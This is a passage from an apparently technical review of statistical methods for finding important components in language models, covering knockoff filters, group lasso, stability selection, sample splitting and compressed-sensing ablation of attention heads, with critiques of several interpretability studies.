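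2.1, 1.9, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, −0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2.

| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

At q = 0.2 the threshold is 0.5, and she selects ten features. At q = 0.1 she selects none. The numerator is always at least 1, so the estimate can be at most q only if the list has at least 1/q features. Knockoff+ therefore selects either no features or at least 10 at q = 0.1, and either none or at least 20 at q = 0.05. If three features had overwhelming evidence and the rest had none, it would select nothing.

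The plain knockoff filter leaves out the 1 in the numerator and would select ten features here even at q = 0.1. But it guarantees control only of a modified FDR, which adds 1/q to the number of selections in the denominator. This guarantee is much weaker when few features are selected. In Candès and colleagues' simulations, the plain filter exceeded the ordinary FDR target only slightly, and only when power was very low.

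Both filters control an average over repeated studies. In *Error-Based Knockoffs Inference for Controlled Feature Selection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues applied model-X knockoffs to 800 simulated datasets and found that the false share in a single dataset could be far above the target. They propose training a prediction model on one part of the data, then replacing a feature with its knockoff in the other part and counting how often the prediction error rises. For a null feature, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, so it yields a p-value. With these p-values, a researcher can use Holm's rule, which has no minimum list length. But she has to handle ties separately. If the model ignores a feature, replacing it never changes the error, so the count is zero, and under the published formula that would be strong evidence that the feature matters.

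### Group knockoffs

In a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants, Candès and colleagues dealt with near-duplicates by clustering correlated variants and testing one representative of each cluster. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, but each discovery concerned a cluster rather than a single variant.

Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, instead keep every member of a group in the model. Their null hypothesis is that the whole group adds nothing once the regression includes all the other groups. Only whole groups now have to be exchangeable with their knockoffs, which allows D to have non-zero entries between members of the same group. For each group G, they set the corresponding block of D to

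D_G = γΣ_G,

where Σ_G contains the correlations within the group, and γ is the largest value up to 1 that the eigenvalue condition permits.

Group knockoffs can be much less correlated with the original features than ordinary knockoffs are. Suppose that A and B, with their correlation of 0.99, form a group, and that features in different groups are uncorrelated. Then γ is 1 and the knockoff pair is uncorrelated with the original pair, whereas with ordinary knockoffs the correlation between each feature and its copy was at least 0.98. After constructing the knockoffs, the researcher runs a group lasso, whose penalty keeps or drops whole groups, computes one W per group and applies the same threshold rule.

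Dai and Barber tested the method in simulations with 3,000 observations and 1,000 variables in 200 groups of five, with real effects in 20 of the groups. As the correlation within groups rose from 0 to 0.9, ordinary knockoffs quickly lost power, while group knockoffs lost little. Both kept the group-level FDR below the target of 20%. The groups were uncorrelated with one another in this comparison. γ and the gain in power would be smaller for layers of a network, which are correlated because they read from and write to the same residual stream.

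The minimum list length now applies to groups. With the 12 layers of GPT-2 small as groups, knockoff+ at q = 0.1 can report either at least ten layers or none. At q = 0.05 the minimum is 20, so it can never report any. If the 64 dimensions of each head form a group instead, there are 144 groups, and a list of ten or 20 is possible.

Running knockoffs separately for each of several behaviours and merging the lists can push the FDR above its target. This happened when Dai and Barber did so for five outcomes, because the real findings tended to be the same for every outcome, while the false ones differed and so accumulated in the merged list. Treating a variable's coefficients for all the outcomes as one group largely avoided the problem.

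### Enkhbayar's study of sentiment features

Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to SAE features in the language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. From an SAE with 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 3, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He constructed equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. At q = 0.1, knockoff+ gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 features.

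The threshold rule implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less, compared with 129 that had a W of 0.158 or more. If the signs of null features were fair coin flips, this would be strong evidence that many of the 512 features carry information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution fitted to the activations, despite claiming that the method doesn't assume normality. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. If a feature fires with constant strength on 5% of sentences, a normal variable with the same mean and variance is negative about 40% of the time. Such knockoffs match the features' means and correlations but don't satisfy the exchange property.

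This can produce false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends only on whether feature A fires, and feature B always fires with A but at an unrelated strength. B is null, because A's value already shows whether both fired. But a linear model predicts sentiment better from both strengths than from A's alone, so it gives B a non-zero coefficient. B's Gaussian knockoff lacks B's pattern of zeros and doesn't help in the same way. W for B therefore tends to be positive, and more data makes the error more likely.

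Some evidence suggests that Gaussian knockoffs tolerate departures from normality. Candès and colleagues tested them on real genetic data, in which each variable takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, with outcomes simulated from a known set of those variables. The FDR stayed at or below the target. Enkhbayar could have run the same kind of test on real SAE activations with simulated labels, but does not report one.

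Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. This filter is legitimate because it doesn't use the sentiment labels, but it changes the null hypothesis, which now concerns what a feature adds to the other 511 rather than to the whole dictionary. A selected feature may only be a proxy for one of the 32,256 that were left out. High activity is also a doubtful sign that a feature is meaningful. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked SAE features in two larger Pythia models by how often they fired, the top features were always on and had "the" as their top token.

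The filter selects features for their high W, so some separation between selected and unselected features is inevitable. The average W of the selected features was 5.40 times the average absolute W of the rest. Enkhbayar calls this a signal-to-noise ratio and considers anything above 2 or 3 meaningful, but the top quarter of random, normally distributed values would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also reports a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79 between the two sets, whereas the same random values would give about 2.7. The shortage of large negative values is better evidence than either number.

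Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information and 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the filter limits only false selections, not the number of real features it misses. Equicorrelated knockoffs can miss many, as can any method when features are near-duplicates. Enkhbayar's figures suggest that the filter did miss real features. The 383 unselected features had an average W of 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. If all of them were null, the average should be zero or slightly lower, because the filter had removed the largest positive values.

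A negative W also doesn't mark a feature as misleading, although Enkhbayar suggests this for the five lowest values (−0.445 to −0.297). About half of all null features with a non-zero W should have a negative one, and the filter uses the negative values to estimate the number of false selections. With a new random draw of knockoffs, some of the same features could well have positive values.

Enkhbayar reports that the classifier is 77.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but this is its accuracy on the training sentences. The paper also describes the classifier inconsistently, saying in one place that it uses only the 129 selected features and in another that it uses all 512 features and their knockoffs. The difference matters because an ordinary linear regression with 1,024 columns would fit random labels for 4,096 sentences with about 72% accuracy, while one with 129 columns would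 reach about 57%. The lasso penalty reduces such overfitting by an unknown amount, so only accuracy on new sentences would show how well the features predict the labels.

Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Even if every assumption held, 10% would limit only the average proportion of false positives over many studies, and this study used a single random seed. He acknowledges that the selected features need not cause the model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, count the study among those that control selection errors but do not test the effect of intervening on a feature.

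### Why knockoffs may select nothing

Knockoffs selected none of Khera's 89 candidate features, whereas e-BH selected six. The minimum list length could explain why knockoffs selected none. To select any features, knockoff+ would have had to select at least 20 at q = 0.05, or at least ten at q = 0.1. If only about six features carried information, it would most likely have selected none, however strong the evidence for those six.

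This explanation is unconfirmed. Khera's abstract gives 0.05 as the level for e-BH but doesn't specify the level for the knockoff filter or whether it was knockoff+. The plain filter has no minimum number of selections and could have selected six features. Correlated features may also have made the knockoffs too similar to the originals.

The two methods also test different null hypotheses. Ablating a feature with a near-duplicate downstream could harm performance even if the feature's activation added little to a prediction from the other 88 features. The W values would help distinguish these explanations. Six large positive values with no negative ones of similar size would point to the minimum list length. A roughly symmetric distribution would point to low power or to features that add nothing to one another.

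## Regression that keeps or drops whole groups

The knockoff filter often takes its scores from a lasso or a group lasso. Researchers also use these regressions on their own to choose components, although neither guarantees anything about false findings. The group lasso suits attention heads because it can treat the 64 numbers a head computes for each token as one unit.

### From the lasso to the group lasso

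Suppose a researcher records the output of every head in GPT-2 small on many prompts and wants to predict an outcome y, such as the logit difference. With 144 heads of 64 dimensions each, the data matrix X has 9,216 columns. Least squares would give practically every column a non-zero coefficient. The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimises

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ_j |β_j|.

The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises the size of each coefficient, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless its column explains enough of what the other columns leave unexplained to outweigh the penalty.

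The solution is simple if the columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they don't overlap. Let z = Xᵀy be the least-squares coefficients. The lasso then moves each of them towards zero by λ and stops at zero:

β̂_j = sign(z_j) × max(|z_j| − λ, 0).

With λ = 4, a coefficient of 6 becomes 2 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 0.

The lasso may keep three of a head's 64 columns and drop the other 61, which is awkward if the question is whether the head matters. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006, minimises

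½‖y − Σ_g X_g β_g‖² + λ Σ_g √p_g ‖β_g‖,

where X_g contains the p_g columns of group g, and ‖β_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Group g enters the model exactly when

‖X_gᵀ r_g‖ > λ√p_g,

where r_g is the part of y that the other groups leave unexplained. If the condition fails, all the group's coefficients are zero. With orthonormal columns, the solution is

β̂_g = max(0, 1 − λ√p_g / ‖z_g‖) × z_g,

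which multiplies all the coefficients of a group by the same factor. The √p_g compensates for group size. If z_g is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, its length is about √p_g, so large groups would otherwise enter too easily. Dividing both sides of the entry condition by √p_g shows that the group lasso in effect compares λ with the root mean square of the group's coefficients.

### Weak signals in many dimensions and strong signals in one

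Suppose the 9,216 columns are orthonormal and each z_j is the true coefficient plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A standard choice of λ for the lasso is √(2 ln 9,216) = 4.27, roughly the largest value that noise alone would produce. At least one noise value exceeds it about one time in six. The group lasso has the same risk of keeping at least one head that is pure noise with a λ of only 1.27, because it makes only 144 comparisons and the root mean square of 64 noise values is nearly always close to 1. The table shows how often each method finds two kinds of head.

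| True coefficients of the head | Lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in all 64 dimensions | 3% | 90% |
| 6 in one dimension, 0 in the other 63 | 96% | 39% |

The first head's root mean square is typically √2 = 1.41, although none of its coefficients stands out from the noise. The second head has one strong coefficient, but the other 63 are only noise, so its root mean square is typically √(100/64) = 1.25, just below the threshold.

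For attention heads, however, the lasso's success with the second head depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating a head's 64 dimensions, and its output weights to match, doesn't change what the rest of the network receives. But a suitable rotation turns a single coefficient of 6 into 64 coefficients of 0.75, and the lasso's chance of finding the head drops from 96% to about 1%. The group lasso gives the same answer in any rotation because rotating β_g doesn't change its length. The axes aren't arbitrary for neurons, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately.

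The group lasso shrinks the coefficients of the groups it keeps, so they underestimate effect size. For a head with a root mean square of 1.41, the shrinkage factor is 1 − 1.27/1.41, or about 0.1, so the group lasso keeps the head but removes about 90% of its estimated effect. Researchers often refit the chosen columns without a penalty to undo the shrinkage.

### Sparse, overlapping and elastic-net variants

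The sparse group lasso uses both penalties, λ₁ Σ|β_j| + λ₂ Σ√p_g‖β_g‖. It can drop whole heads and single dimensions within the heads it keeps. With orthonormal columns, it first moves every z_j towards zero by λ₁, then applies the group formula with λ₂ to the result. In the example above, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.64 again give a one-in-six risk of keeping a pure-noise head. With these values, the method finds the first head about 74% of the time and the second about 80%.

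Groups may also overlap. For example, a Name Mover Head belongs to its layer and to the functional class of Name Movers. If the researcher adds up the penalties of all the groups, a head drops out if any of its groups is zero. She can discard a whole layer, but she can't keep the Name Movers while discarding the rest of their layers. The latent group lasso solves this by giving each head a separate copy of its coefficients for every group that contains it. The head's final coefficients are the sum of these copies, so it stays in the model if at least one of its groups does.

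Near-duplicate columns cause a further difficulty. If two columns are identical, the lasso penalty is the same however it divides the coefficient between them, and a little noise can make one column take everything. The elastic net adds a squared penalty, (λ₂/2) Σβ_j², which is smallest when the two share the coefficient equally. For two columns of length 1 with correlation r and coefficients of the same sign, the coefficients can differ by at most

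‖y‖ × √(2(1 − r)) / λ₂.

The difference shrinks to zero as the columns become identical. Adding the squared penalty to a group lasso similarly makes near-duplicate groups more likely to enter the model together.

### Sparse regression on neurons and attention scores

Most published uses on neural networks select single components rather than groups. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons. The probes were for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the part of speech of a word, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Finding the best k neurons is hard because the number of possible sets grows quickly with k. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small form 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples.

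Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest rank neurons by the difference between their mean activations on the two classes, or by their coefficients in a lasso-type probe. Another repeatedly refits the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest coefficients. For small k, an optimisation algorithm can find a provably optimal set, but only among the neurons that pass an initial filter on mean differences. This filter may remove a neuron that is informative only in combination with others.

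Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out text, which prevents a set of neurons that fits the training data by chance from looking better than it is. High accuracy on held-out text still doesn't show that the probe found the intended property. If the examples contrast politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will do well. In early layers, they found that models represent many properties with combinations of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to specialise in one property, such as whether a text is Python code.

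Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used a lasso penalty to see which attention heads help to detect false or unsupported answers. An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention but carries little meaning, often the first token of the text. For each head, they recorded the highest average amounts of attention that tokens received from later tokens. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model yielded 6,720 such scores. With the penalty, a logistic regression kept between 38 and 228 of them, depending on the dataset, and predicted about as well as it did without the penalty.

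To compare layers, Binkowski and colleagues added up the absolute coefficients in each layer and found the largest totals in the middle and final layers. These totals summarise a selection of individual scores, not of whole layers. If scores in two layers carry the same information, the penalty may keep those in one layer and drop those in the other, so a low total doesn't show that a layer is uninformative. SHAP, a second measure of importance, spread importance over more scores, but its top-ranked scores were largely the same.

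### Head Pursuit and CircuitLasso

Greedy selection is an alternative to a penalty. Matching pursuit starts with no columns, adds the one that best matches the unexplained part of the data, refits and repeats. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to the outputs of attention heads. Each column is a direction from the model's output layer and corresponds to a token, such as "December". The algorithm chooses directions for all prompts at once, so each direction's coefficients across prompts are included or excluded as a group.

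To find heads for a concept such as countries, Basile and colleagues restrict the directions to country names and run the algorithm on each head separately. They then rank the heads by the share of variance that these directions explain, so the greedy step chooses only the words within each head. If two heads write the same information, both will rank highly. In a greedy search over heads, the second would be redundant once the first had been added.

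They tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs in Mistral-7B. Reversing eight heads (0.8% of the model's total) noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions with a country as the answer, while performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random sets of heads from the same layers had little effect. They chose the country heads on training questions and measured the effect on separate ones, so this comparison avoids the selection bias discussed below. Reversing 32 heads chosen using toxic words cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one benchmark and 49% on another.

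Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use the lasso to find connections between components. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component's activations from those of components earlier in the network:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ|A_ij|, with A_ij = 0 unless i comes before j.

In CircuitLasso, each row of X holds one component's activations over all inputs, and a non-zero A_ij becomes an edge of the circuit. The method runs the network once per input and needs no ablations. Yin and colleagues compared it with two methods that estimate the effects of interventions, using 16 small transformers with known circuits and one IOI circuit. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the known ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 and 3.61 for the other two methods. It took 16 seconds per case, while the others took 49 and 34.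 Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors.

Because a network's activations are deterministic, the residual term reflects non-linear computation and components left out of the model rather than random noise. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the result as a map of dependencies and warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a test of grammatical judgement. Some paths were plausible, such as a series of features for words ending in "-self" in layers 8 to 12. But the method also linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a "-self" feature, probably because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentences.

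A practical test was more encouraging. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. Using features from Pythia-70M, the classifier was 61.9% accurate on a test set where the two were independent. They ranked SAE features by their lasso coefficients, picked out by hand those related to gender and set them to zero, which raised accuracy to 90.5%. An intervention-based method reached 88.5% but took seven times as long. This shows that the ranking helped find the gender features, although the manual selection also contributed.

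CircuitLasso penalises each coefficient separately. It would become a group lasso over connections if it instead penalised the Euclidean norm of each block of coefficients between two components.

### Group penalties in pruning

Probes with a group penalty over heads or layers seem rare. Researchers more often fit a separate probe to each layer. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, fits them with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. Separate probes show where information is available, but not whether one layer has information that another lacks.

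Engineers more often use group penalties to make networks smaller. In *GASL*, Torfi, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) group all the weights of a neuron or of an image filter and add the length of each group's weight vector to the training objective. This penalty applies to the network's own weights, so training changes the network until some of its parts can be removed, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged and selects among its activations.

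Pruning without a group penalty can also remove natural groups. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes attention heads that share keys and values as one unit, choosing those whose removal least harms next-token prediction. With or without a group penalty, surviving the pruning is weak evidence about a particular behaviour, because the criterion is general performance and a part that contributes to the behaviour may be removed if another part can replace it.

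### Why selection is not a test

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and keeping the λ whose fit best predicts the rest. The best λ for prediction is often too small to identify the right columns. Suppose 100 of the 9,216 orthonormal columns have a true coefficient of 6 and the rest have a coefficient of 0. Expected prediction error is lowest at a λ of about 1.9, where the lasso keeps all of those 100 columns and about 500 of the others.

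With a λ of 4.27, it would keep about 96 real columns and usually no noise columns. But it would also shrink every real coefficient by 4.27 instead of 1.9, which hurts prediction more than 500 tiny false coefficients do.

Tuning for prediction is appropriate when prediction is the goal. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained lasso-type probes on SAE features for 113 classification tasks and chose the probes' settings using validation data. When they selected the best method for each task by validation score, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as candidates slightly lowered average test performance. They note that choosing among many SAEs by test score could have made SAEs look better than the alternatives.

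The same work shows how irrelevant features can get into a predictive set. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that differed most between the classes was for materials used in scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the most relevant of the eight, the probe did slightly better on text in other languages.

More data reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated components. Suppose the outcome is the sum of the activations of two uncorrelated heads, A and B, each summarised by one column of length 1. A third head, C, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them and no effect of its own. C's overlap with the outcome is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while A and B each have an overlap of 1, so C enters first as the researcher lowers λ. The lasso keeps only C for λ between 0.7 and 1.2, and all three heads for smaller values.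 No λ selects just A and B, even without noise. Whole groups can replace one another in the same way under a group lasso.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection in 2010 to limit the number of false selections. The researcher draws a random half of the prompts, runs the lasso or group lasso on it, and notes which heads it selects. She repeats this, say, 100 times and reports the heads selected in at least a share π of the runs, where π is above one half. If a run selects q of the m heads on average, then

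expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)m).

The proof pairs up halves that have no prompts in common. A head selected in at least a fraction π of the runs must be selected in both halves of at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs. For example, a head selected in 90% of the runs must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. The theorem assumes that heads without an effect are all equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than random guessing. A head without an effect then has a chance of at most q/m of being selected in one half, and at most (q/m)² of being selected in both. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is selected in both halves of at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs is at most (q/m)²/(2π − 1). Summing this over the heads without an effect, of which there are at most m, gives the bound.

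For GPT-2 small, with π = 0.9 and an average of ten heads per run, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 144) = 0.87 false heads. To keep it below 0.05, which would also control the FWER at 5%, she could select only about two heads per run. In practice she fixes q and π first, then adjusts λ to match instead of choosing it by cross-validation.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that all heads without an effect are equally likely to be selected. Head C in the example above violates this assumption, because the lasso would select C in nearly every half. A high selection frequency shows that a result doesn't depend on a few prompts, but when heads are correlated, the lasso can select the same wrong head every time.

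Near-duplicate heads cause the opposite error. If two interchangeable heads are each selected in about half the runs, neither reaches 90%, even though one or the other is selected nearly every time. She can avoid this by grouping them beforehand and counting how often the group is selected. As with permutation tests, she should draw whole documents or templates rather than single tokens.

### Groups learned from data

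The architecture supplies some groups, such as heads and layers, but neurons that work together may be spread over many layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without naming any behaviour in advance. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted token as

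|activation × gradient of the token's log-probability|

and recorded the top five neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if they appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting graph into communities.

A link required at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8. Counts of rare events can reach that z-score by chance much more often than normally distributed counts, which would practically never do so. For example, if two neurons would appear together 0.3 times on average by chance, five joint appearances give a z-score of about 8.6, and five or more occur by chance about 16 times in a million. Llama-3.1-8B has billions of pairs of neurons, so some links could well be accidental.

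For this reason, the tests on a further 10 million prompts matter more than the strict threshold. A community passed on a prompt if removing it, in some or all of its layers, changed the prediction substantially, but removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers did not. At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts. The search tries many communities and combinations of layers for each prompt, so some will pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues report that a random baseline reached 3%, which suggests that luck accounts for a substantial minority of the successes.

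One community consists of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues removed every possible subset and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any single neuron, even the strongest, left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so ablating neurons one at a time would miss the group's effect. In another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

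The clustering puts each neuron in at most one community at a given resolution, although a neuron may have several roles. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) allow overlapping groups. They arrange the activations of one layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product:

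A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

Each column of Z lists the neuron weights for one group, and keeping only the largest weights makes the group small. Y records how strongly each group is active on each token. Groups for different days of the week shared a core of neurons and differed in a few others.

Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each group from the texts that activated it most, then write new sentences that did or didn't fit the description. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. This is a fairer test than reusing the texts that suggested the description. For steering, which means amplifying a group to influence the model's output, they tried 14 combinations of strength and sign on each group and kept the best score. Keeping the best of 14 raises the score of even a useless group, so comparisons with other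 methods are informative only if those methods are scored the same way.

SAE features can form groups because a larger dictionary often splits one concept into several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". They detected such splits with sparse probes. If accuracy jumps when a probe can use one more feature, that feature probably covers part of the concept that the others miss.

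This method can still leave the group incomplete. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with "s" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word supplies the first-letter information. They call this absorption and found it in every SAE they tested. A sparse probe gains little from a feature that helps with only one word, so it will tend to omit the absorbing features. Ablating the selected group would then leave the model able to spell "short".

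### Testing a group on the data that formed it

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads differs between two kinds of prompt, and their test statistics are independent. A researcher computes all 144 statistics, groups the 12 largest (ignoring sign) and tests the group's sum of squares on the same prompts. For a group chosen in advance, the sum would average 12, and a value above 21 would be significant at 0.05. For the 12 largest of 144, it averages about 56, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in ten million. Shuffling the labels in an ordinary permutation test doesn't correct this if she keeps the group fixed, because she chose the group using the real labels.

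She can fix the test by choosing a new group in every shuffle, the same way she chose one with the real labels. This gives a valid test of whether any of the 144 heads has an effect, but not of whether the chosen 12 do. Groups formed without using the labels don't need to be chosen again in each shuffle, just like the links in a cluster test.

Sample splitting is more general. She forms the group on one half of the prompts and tests it on the other half, where the group can be treated as fixed in advance. Testing on fewer prompts reduces power. For a head whose means differ by half a standard deviation, going from 64 to 32 prompts of each kind lowers the power at the 0.05 level from about 80% to about 50%. Prompts from the same document or template must again stay together, this time in the same half.

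Swapping the halves lets every prompt be used for both selection and testing. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models combine pieces of evidence, selects 15 to 17 heads per model in one fold and measures how widely their attention spreads in the other, then swaps the folds. The two results can concern different heads and are not strictly independent. A simple way to combine them is to double the smaller p-value. A different random split can give a different answer, so Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009) suggested repeating the split many times. Twice the median p-value is then a valid p-value for a null hypothesis fixed in advance, if each split that doesn't select the component counts as a p-value of 1.

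Selective inference uses all the data for both steps and corrects the p-value for the selection. It asks how surprising a result is among datasets that would have led to the same selection. In the orthonormal example, the lasso with λ = 4.27 keeps a column only if its coefficient exceeds 4.27 in size, so the corrected p-value is

P(|noise| ≥ |z|) / P(|noise| > 4.27).

A coefficient of 4.5 has an ordinary p-value of 0.000007 but a corrected p-value of 0.35, because a noise value that has passed 4.27 often also reaches 4.5. A coefficient of 6 still has a corrected p-value of 0.0001. For the group lasso, the same calculation uses the length of the group's coefficient vector. A head whose coefficients have a root mean square of 1.41, just above the threshold of 1.27, has a corrected p-value of about 0.003.

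These p-values correct for the selection, but a researcher who tests several selected heads must still correct for the number of tests. With correlated columns, the set of datasets that lead to the same selection has a more complicated shape. Statisticians have derived this set for the lasso and for some group methods, usually assuming normally distributed noise and a λ fixed in advance. If the researcher chose λ by cross-validation or looked at several clusterings before choosing one, the correction has to include those steps too, and sample splitting is usually easier.

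## Finding groups by ablating many components together

The regressions in the previous section mostly choose components by their activations, so a chosen head may not affect the model's behaviour. A researcher can instead use ablations as the predictors. She ablates many heads at once, measures the model's performance, repeats this with other sets of heads, and infers from the results which heads matter. This can take far fewer runs than ablating heads one at a time, and it can in principle find heads that matter only together.

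### Why single ablations can miss a group

Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a task. Let m_A be 1 if the researcher ablates A and 0 if she doesn't, and define m_B in the same way. If the model loses L points of performance without both heads, then

loss = L × m_A × m_B.

Ablating either head A or head B alone does not weaken the behaviour, so a search that ablates one head at a time will miss both. Both heads may always perform the same function, or B may take over only when A is ablated. The second case is called self-repair, and the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are an example.

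Now suppose she ablates each head independently with probability r. Ablating A makes a difference only when B is also ablated, so its average effect is rL, which is L/2 at r = 0.5 and L/20 at r = 0.05. If any one of three heads is enough, the average effect of ablating one of them is r²L, or L/4 and L/400 at the same values of r.

A high rate therefore seems better. A low rate shrinks the effect and leaves fewer runs without A, so for a given amount of noise, the number of runs she needs is proportional to 1/(r³(1 − r)). That number is about 500 times as large at r = 0.05 as at r = 0.5.

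But a high rate damages the whole model. At r = 0.5, GPT-2 small would lose about 72 of its 144 heads, and few behaviours would survive that. Once performance has fallen to zero, ablating A can't lower it further. Losing just a few heads can be enough to cause this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports two heads in Llama-3.1-8B for which ablating either one alone reduces accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 78.5% to about 1%. Three quarters of runs would lack at least one of these heads at r = 0.5, compared with about a tenth at r = 0.05.

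Low rates keep the model working but rarely remove both A and B. With 100 runs at r = 0.05, the chance that at least one run removes both is only 22%. She could instead test every pair, which takes 10,296 runs for GPT-2 small and 523,776 for a model with 1,024 heads. Testing every group quickly becomes impossible as the groups get larger.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a set of methods for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. For ablations, the signal is a list x with one entry per head, the change in performance that ablating the head causes. The researcher draws M random masks, each of which specifies the heads to ablate in one run. She writes them as the rows of a matrix Φ, with a 1 for each ablated head and a 0 for each intact one. If y contains the performance in each run and β₀ is the performance of the intact model, then

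y = β₀ + Φx + ε,

where ε covers noise and everything else that the sum of single effects misses. With fewer runs than heads, infinitely many lists x fit the data equally well. The lasso favours a list with few non-zero entries, and she reports the heads with the most negative coefficients.

An example with one important head shows why so few runs can be enough. Each of 1,024 heads gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written with ten binary digits. The first run ablates all heads whose first digit is 1, the second run ablates all heads whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the other heads have no effect, performance falls in exactly the runs that ablate the important head, so each run gives one digit of its number. Ablating heads one at a time could take up to 1,023 runs.

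If k of N heads are important, a run with two possible outcomes can at best rule out about half of the remaining candidate sets. There are about 9 trillion sets of five heads among 1,024, so narrowing them to one takes about 43 halvings. The number of halvings grows roughly with k log(N/k). Doubling the number of heads therefore adds only about five halvings, but doubles the number of single ablations. The number of runs needed with random masks grows in the same way, because two different sets of heads rarely predict the same performance in every run.

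Real networks need more runs than this, both because of noise and because the binary scheme ablates half the heads. At r = 0.02, a run ablates any particular head only one time in fifty, so most runs rule out few candidates. Finding a single important head among 1,024 would take at least 71 runs, even without noise.

The method also assumes that only a few heads matter much (sparsity) and that the effects of the important heads roughly add up. If hundreds of heads each contribute a little, their combined effect varies from mask to mask and makes the individual contributions hard to detect. Heads A and B violate the second assumption. The best additive approximation gives each of them a coefficient of −rL, which at a low rate is so small that the lasso may well set it to zero. Compressed sensing reduces the compute needed for the search, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundant heads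 at the low rates that keep a model working.

### Maths, code, swearing and rhyming heads

Bair and colleagues used the method on six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads. They looked for heads behind four capabilities: solving maths problems, writing code, swearing and rhyming. For each mask, they set the outputs of 1% to 5% of the heads to zero and measured performance, using 100 problems for maths and code. They then ablated the five heads with the most negative lasso coefficients and tested the model on the full datasets. The table gives the smallest and largest performance drops among the six models, in percentage points and averaged over three random seeds.

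| Capability | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
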